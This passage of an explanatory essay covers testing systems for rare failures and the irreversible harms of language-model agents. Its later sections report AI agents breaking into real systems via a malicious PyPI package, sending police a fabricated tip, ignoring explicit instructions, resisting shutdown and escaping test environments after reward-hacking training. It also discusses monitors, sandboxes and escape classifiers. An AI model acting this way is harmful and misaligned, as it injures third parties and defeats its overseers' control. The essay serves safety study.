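In 10,000 simulated trips, the robot meets the fog about 100 times. Suppose it falls into the canal on 20 of those foggy trips and never on a clear day. Without weights, its risk would seem to be 1 in 500 per trip. Weighting each fall by 0.0001 reduces the total to 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 of a fall, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives a risk of 1 in 5 million. This is correct, since the fog really comes once in a million trips and the robot falls in on a fifth of foggy trips. If the simulator had shown fog only as often as it really occurs, the designer would have needed about five million trips, on average, to see one fall.

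The method works because the simulator's probabilities cancel out. If p is the real probability of a situation, q its probability in the simulator, and c the chance of failure there, the weighted average is

sum of q × (p ÷ q) × c = sum of p × c

which is the real risk. However, this requires q to be above zero wherever a failure is possible. If the simulator never produces the fog, the designer will see no falls and estimate the risk as zero. A very small q can also mislead. If a situation is a thousand times rarer in the simulator than in life, each failure there counts a thousand times, but a short test will probably contain none.

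### Finding a failure in minutes

A designer who doesn't know which situations are dangerous can train a program to look for them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for a simulated car, which could crash into a wall, and a simulated human body, which could fall over. By the end of training, these agents failed so rarely that there were few examples to learn from. But earlier versions had failed often, so the researchers used those failures to train a network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. They then drew many starting conditions at a time, tested the agent on the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

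| Median number of runs to find one failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Human body | 110,000 | 33 |

By the rule of three, random testing of the simulated human body would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The agent was trained for fewer than 300,000 runs, so a developer could easily test it for as many runs as it was trained for and conclude that it never falls.

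Uesato and colleagues also used the predictions for importance sampling. A starting condition with a predicted 25% chance of failure had a 50% chance of being tested, while one with a predicted 0.01% chance of failure had a 1% chance. By weighting the results to correct for this uneven sampling, they could estimate the car's true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 750 runs instead of 11,000.

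A simpler search repeated the starts from which the agent had failed during training. It usually worked better than random testing on the simulated human body, but it found no failures for one agent, which had learned to cope with those starts but still fell from others. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the guided search, which is that its predictions will not help find the finished agent's failures if these look nothing like its earlier ones.

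### Stories without injuries

Finding failures is useful for training only if the system learns to handle more than those examples. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a language model that added one sentence to a short story. A second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Letting one through stood in for a real catastrophe.

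The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then collected three more sets designed to fool it. People wrote the first set by hand, and another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased those examples to make the second. For the third, people used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

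| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to fool it without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool but did not measurably improve it on ordinary stories. It already missed very few harmful examples there, because the researchers had made it so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless ones. The test therefore could not have detected a modest improvement.

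In a small sample, the injuries that hired attackers got past the retrained classifier seemed somewhat less serious. The worst example before retraining had one character look at another's hand and say "It's your only one!" The worst one afterwards only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the retrained classifier themselves, using different tricks, they found more serious examples with direct injuries. The longer search times therefore showed only how well the classifier resisted the hired attackers.

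### Generated crashes for self-driving cars

Ordinary driving produces very few crashes to learn from, so developers of self-driving cars have a practical reason to simulate disasters. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two driving systems, UniAD and SparseDrive, on realistic generated scenes of dangerous situations, then tested them in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulated test of collision avoidance. UniAD's collision rate fell only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.2%, while SparseDrive's fell from 52.7% to 28.2%.

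SparseDrive had apparently learned from the generated scenes to respond better to dangers it could already see, and part of this carried over to scenes from a different source. The researchers had also given it a fixed set of 27 paths to choose from instead of 18, but the extra paths did not explain the improvement, because adding them without training on the generated scenes raised the collision rate to 57.0%. Better vision is also unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because the expanded system detected the other road user 93.5% of the time before this training and 96.7% afterwards.

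The test was still a simulation, and even after training, the car hit something in more than a quarter of runs. *OpenLongTail* (2026) compares training on generated rare events with training on real recordings of them, including roadworks and unusual vehicles, but it also measures the results in a simulator. Neither comparison shows how many crashes the training would prevent on a real road.

Generated dangers can also be unrealistic. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a program told to make scenes more dangerous may produce scenes that could not happen. If the program makes cars jump sideways, for example, a driving system may learn to brake for a danger that does not exist and get no better at avoiding real ones. The survey adds that the field still lacks standard ways to measure how realistic such scenes are, how many kinds of rare event they cover,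 and how much they improve safety.

Other researchers try to keep the dangers difficult and varied as the driver improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) notes that a better driver's remaining failures are rarer and harder to find, so its method trains the adversary and the driver together. *VILTA* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text as the adversary, because earlier methods of generating dangers during training had difficulty producing varied ones. Such a model could add dangers that the simulator's makers did not think of, though it probably depends on people having described or photographed something similar.

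### Disasters that the simulator leaves out

The main objection to simulated practice, as to evolved instincts, is that some dangers may be missing. The simulator's makers may have left them out. But familiar things in a simulator can combine to cause disasters that its makers didn't foresee. If the simulator includes dogs, leads, wheels and water, an adversary might discover that a lead can wind round a robot's wheel and pull the robot into a canal.

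But no search can find a danger that the simulator cannot produce, and a robot trained in a simulator can even learn to do something deadly. If simulated water does not damage electronics, the robot may learn to take a short cut through the canal.

A learner may not need to meet every disaster in simulation. If it practises on enough different ones, it may learn what they have in common and recognize a new one. There is some evidence for this. In the story experiment, training on the handwritten and paraphrased examples also made the classifier harder to fool with the tool, before it had seen any examples made with the tool. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that its drivers coped better with dangers they had not met in training. It also proves a minimum level of performance on rare real events for an idealized version of the method.

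However, these new dangers still resembled the old ones, since the classifier was tested on new descriptions of injuries and the cars on new traffic situations. A harder test would leave a whole kind of disaster out of training. For example, a designer could train a robot on simulated collisions, fires and falls from ledges, and then place it beside a simulated canal. If the robot kept away from the water, it would have learned something more general than a list of accidents. But its earlier disasters might give it no reason to stop, because the surface of a calm canal is flat and free of obstacles, like a good road.

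## What language-model agents know and do about irreversible harm

A chatbot can explain what water does to electronics without having experienced it. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, including accident reports, safety manuals and complaints from people who deleted the wrong folder. A model that predicts such text well has learned a great deal about what leads to disaster. It starts with knowledge from other people's experience, much as a mouse inherits its reaction to a growing shadow.

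A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that can, for example, send email, run commands on a computer or cancel a flight. The model writes a request, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next request. A chatbot can correct a wrong sentence, but some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Most of the learners in earlier sections lacked information about the danger. A language-model agent often has that information but may not act on it. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model careful, because both careful and reckless people write text. Text can also pass on bad examples. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the AI company Anthropic traced its model Claude's use of blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and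 keen to preserve itself, and says that newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

To avoid an irreversible harm, an agent has to recognize the dangerous action and then stop or ask before taking it. It also has to do this when it is using unfamiliar tools or is close to finishing a task. An agent can do well at one of these and badly at another.

### Judging an action and choosing it

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, compared what models judge with what they choose. They gave three open models a simulated office task with a list of facts and tools. In the main scenarios, one of the tool calls would work but break a stated rule, for example about who may receive some data. The researchers asked each model either to judge that call, answering "allow" or "block", or to choose its next action. In some scenarios, all three models correctly answered "block" when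 asked to judge the call, but still preferred it to the alternatives when choosing an action.

The models' internal activity still contained information about which calls were forbidden while they were choosing a call. Chen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, to detect forbidden calls while a model was judging. They then used the same probe while the model was choosing. Given one forbidden call and one permitted call, the probe ranked them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

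The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in the direction that produced the answer "block". This reliably changed the judgement but hardly affected the choice. Its effect on the choice was only 1% to 4% of that of an equally large alteration designed to change the choice directly. One model, Mistral, did choose differently when an alteration changed its written verdict, so a written verdict can sometimes influence the action that follows.

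These models, at 24 to 32 billion parameters, are much smaller than the leading ones, and the test concerned broken rules rather than irreversible harm. But the results show that an agent can answer a safety quiz correctly and still do the wrong thing, so testing only what a model can recognize would miss such failures.

### Stopping too late

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent checks that the next flight has a window seat before it cancels anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models sometimes cancelled first, discovered that they could not rebook, and then reported the problem. These models recognized that they should stop, but only after the traveller had lost the original flight.

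Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks to measure this. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead in one but refuse or ask in the other, for example because a tool has failed or two records contradict each other. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random would score at most 25%.

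The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. An agent could also fail a pair by refusing a task it should have done, and half of the pairs only asked for information, so the best model's 40.5% failure rate is not a rate of harm. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but a more capable model will not necessarily be better at holding back, because that ability was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks.

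### Momentum and long jobs

AI companies test their own models for destructive actions and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On one test, the total failure rate was 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for the final version of Mythos Preview. Another test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with prefill, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time on this test, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

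The tests differ in other ways, so the gap between 0.8% and 18% does not measure the effect of prefill. But it does show that a low failure rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four safety tests ranked twelve models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. A model's rank on one test is therefore a poor guide to how it will do when the danger or the setting changes.

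A language-model agent can also lose a safety instruction partway through a long task, whereas the DQN on the hill forgot its danger over many games. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction "confirm before acting", the agent carries on as if nobody had given it. Li and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent that had lost an instruction this way took destructive actions against its user's explicit instructions and resisted being shut down.

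### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models were also running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

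In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download software. A security company's scanner ran the package, which sent the company's login details to the model, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems (Virtualization Review, 2026). Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real and stated that publishing the package would then be a real attack. It concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because it did not recognize the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the system date was in 2026.

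The false instructions only partly explain this behaviour. When Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still attacked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two problems: reasoning that explained away the evidence, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

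The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

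Agents have also taken unintended actions outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around a fee or access token to reach data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have called back to check.

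Anthropic judged that these October cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. Still, an invented witness can waste an investigator's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the agent could not withdraw the tip after sending it.

Programming agents have also ignored plain instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a case in which a user told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code". The agent changed core configuration files, and the system would no longer start.

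People have written a great deal about malicious software, false witness statements and broken configuration files, so the agents did not lack descriptions of these dangers. In the PyPI case, the model even described the danger before going ahead.

### Training an agent to ask

If knowledge does not reliably lead to restraint, a developer can train the restraint directly. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) created a simulated office assistant with tools that only calculate, tools that read information, tools that make changes the user can correct, and tools that do things nobody can take back. Sending an email belongs to the last group because the recipient may already have read it. The agent should propose such an action and wait for the user to confirm it.

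Although the instructions stated this rule, an untrained model with 4 billion parameters deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on examples of correct behaviour raised its task success rate from 53% to 99%, and the trained models learned to ask before using the destructive tools they had practised with.

The caution transferred only partly to new tools. On a shopping site that the model had not seen in training, its task success rose from 74% to 83%, but it lost much of its habit of asking for confirmation. It had apparently learned to associate asking with particular tool names rather than with irreversible effects. When Kovalenko and Redchych added labels describing each tool's effect, confirmation on unfamiliar tools improved only a little.

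The kind of training example also mattered. Training the model to avoid specific wrong tool calls added nothing to what it learned from correct ones. Examples of refusals had to be chosen carefully because some public training datasets contain many stock refusals. Training on such data cut the model's accuracy on a separate test of ordinary tool calls from 88.0% to 31.4%, and removing the stock refusals brought it back to 84.8%. A developer who just adds more refusals may therefore make an agent fail at ordinary tasks without making it more careful.

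Training can also make an agent more reckless. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, in which another model imitated the tools, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The trained model still had what it first learned from human writing, but the extra training had rewarded success by any means. Such tasks can get into ordinary training by accident. In spring 2026 Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults, including opportunities to cheat and tasks that did not work.

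### Confirmation and other checks

The simplest check is a written rule. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces one that lets a programming agent edit files and run tests freely but requires it to ask before it deletes files, overwrites published work or sends messages. The stated reason is that pausing causes little trouble, while an unwanted action can do a lot of harm.

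The same calculation applies to Nesse's smoke detector. If asking takes the user half a minute and a wrong deletion would destroy 50 hours of work, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 6,000. But a user who has approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. The rule also lets users turn off confirmation by asking the agent to work more independently.

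An agent can ignore or lose a written rule, so some developers put the check in separate software that examines each call before it runs. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for a way to undo the action. A person first lists what each tool does and how to reverse it. Each step of an undo plan then gets a score:

- full reversal: w
- partial reversal, such as a refund less a fee: w × (1 − loss)
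- no reversal: 0

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1. A plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change a passenger's seat, which scores 0.95, and the date, which loses 30% of the fare. The date change scores 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the gate blocks the plan.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service. The table gives the average reward for completing tasks, where 1 is perfect, for four of their six models.

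| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, with gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The gate helped the weaker agents with airline tasks, perhaps because they made more bad bookings for it to stop. It hindered the stronger agents, and it often did badly in retail, where customers may request actions that are hard to undo. These scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm the gate prevented. A version that asks the user to confirm a doubtful action might lose less reward, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the version that refuses outright.

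In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks commands before an agent runs them. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly stopped 10.0% of valid ones. But a command to delete the wrong folder can be valid, and such a check would let it through.

### Making mistakes survivable

A designer can also change the agent's environment so that mistakes do less damage. If the software copies a database before every change, the user can restore the database after the agent deletes it. If the software holds each outgoing email for ten minutes, the user has time to stop it. These safeguards serve the same purpose as the robot's harness in an earlier section. Like the robot's thermometer, they have to be out of the agent's reach, because backups don't help if the agent can delete them along with the database.

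When an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, it may send the payment again. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study that gave each request a unique key, so that the receiving system could ignore duplicates. The keys reduced repeated actions from 28% to 4% without requiring the agent to be more careful.

A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, contains an agent's mistakes in a similar way, but only if the isolation works. Before the July incidents, Anthropic relied largely on the environment being configured correctly. It now also runs a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Like the Blocker in the Atari games, the classifier stops the action before it takes effect, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements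 that there is no internet. An agent that discovers a connection can then recognize that its environment was described incorrectly without concluding that it may use the connection.

Backups and sandboxes do nothing for an action whose effects have already left the system. Nobody can restore a stranger's privacy from a backup.

### Dangers that nobody has described

On an optimistic view, text gives an agent a broad prior about harm. A model can combine what it has read about water, electronics and steep banks to foresee the danger of a delivery robot falling into a canal, even if it has never read about such an accident. Dennett noted that imagined trials depend on information about the world, which human writing could supply. Chen and colleagues' results give this view some support. Their probe still worked on types of rule left out of its training, so the models seem to represent rule-breaking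 in a fairly general way.

On a more pessimistic view, text covers only what people have noticed and written down. A company might give its agent a new tool called "archive customer" that, through a programmer's mistake, erases the customer's records after a day. A model that has read about archives will expect the tool to keep the records. Text also goes out of date. Mythos 5 took the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, perhaps because most of its training text was older than that, and this made it less careful.

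Both views can be partly right. Text seems to supply general ideas such as theft, deletion and injury, which apply to many new situations, but the agent still needs correct facts about the situation it is in. We cannot tell from the tests and incidents so far how well agents would handle a wholly new kind of danger, because someone has to think of a danger before writing a test for it. Testers could partly get around this by using accidents that happened after a model's training text ended. The evidence does show that prior knowledge of more kinds of danger would not be enough, since agents have also taken actions whose dangers people have described many times.

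### Few disasters so far

Anthropic's searches give an idea of how rare the known incidents were. The company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. A batch of records it had missed contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

The 481 million records contain four break-ins, a rate of less than one in 100 million. In the UK institute's test, the same company's model took unauthorized actions in about one run in five. The two rates count incidents of different severity, but they differ mainly because, in most of the 481 million records, the model had neither the opportunity nor a reason to break into anything. A bound calculated from these records with the rule of three would have the same limitation, because it would count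 those records too.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker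 than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, although METR states that it changed none of its conclusions.

If METR is right about the cause, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about more capable models, because a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe hasn't shown whether it would avoid one if it could. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.
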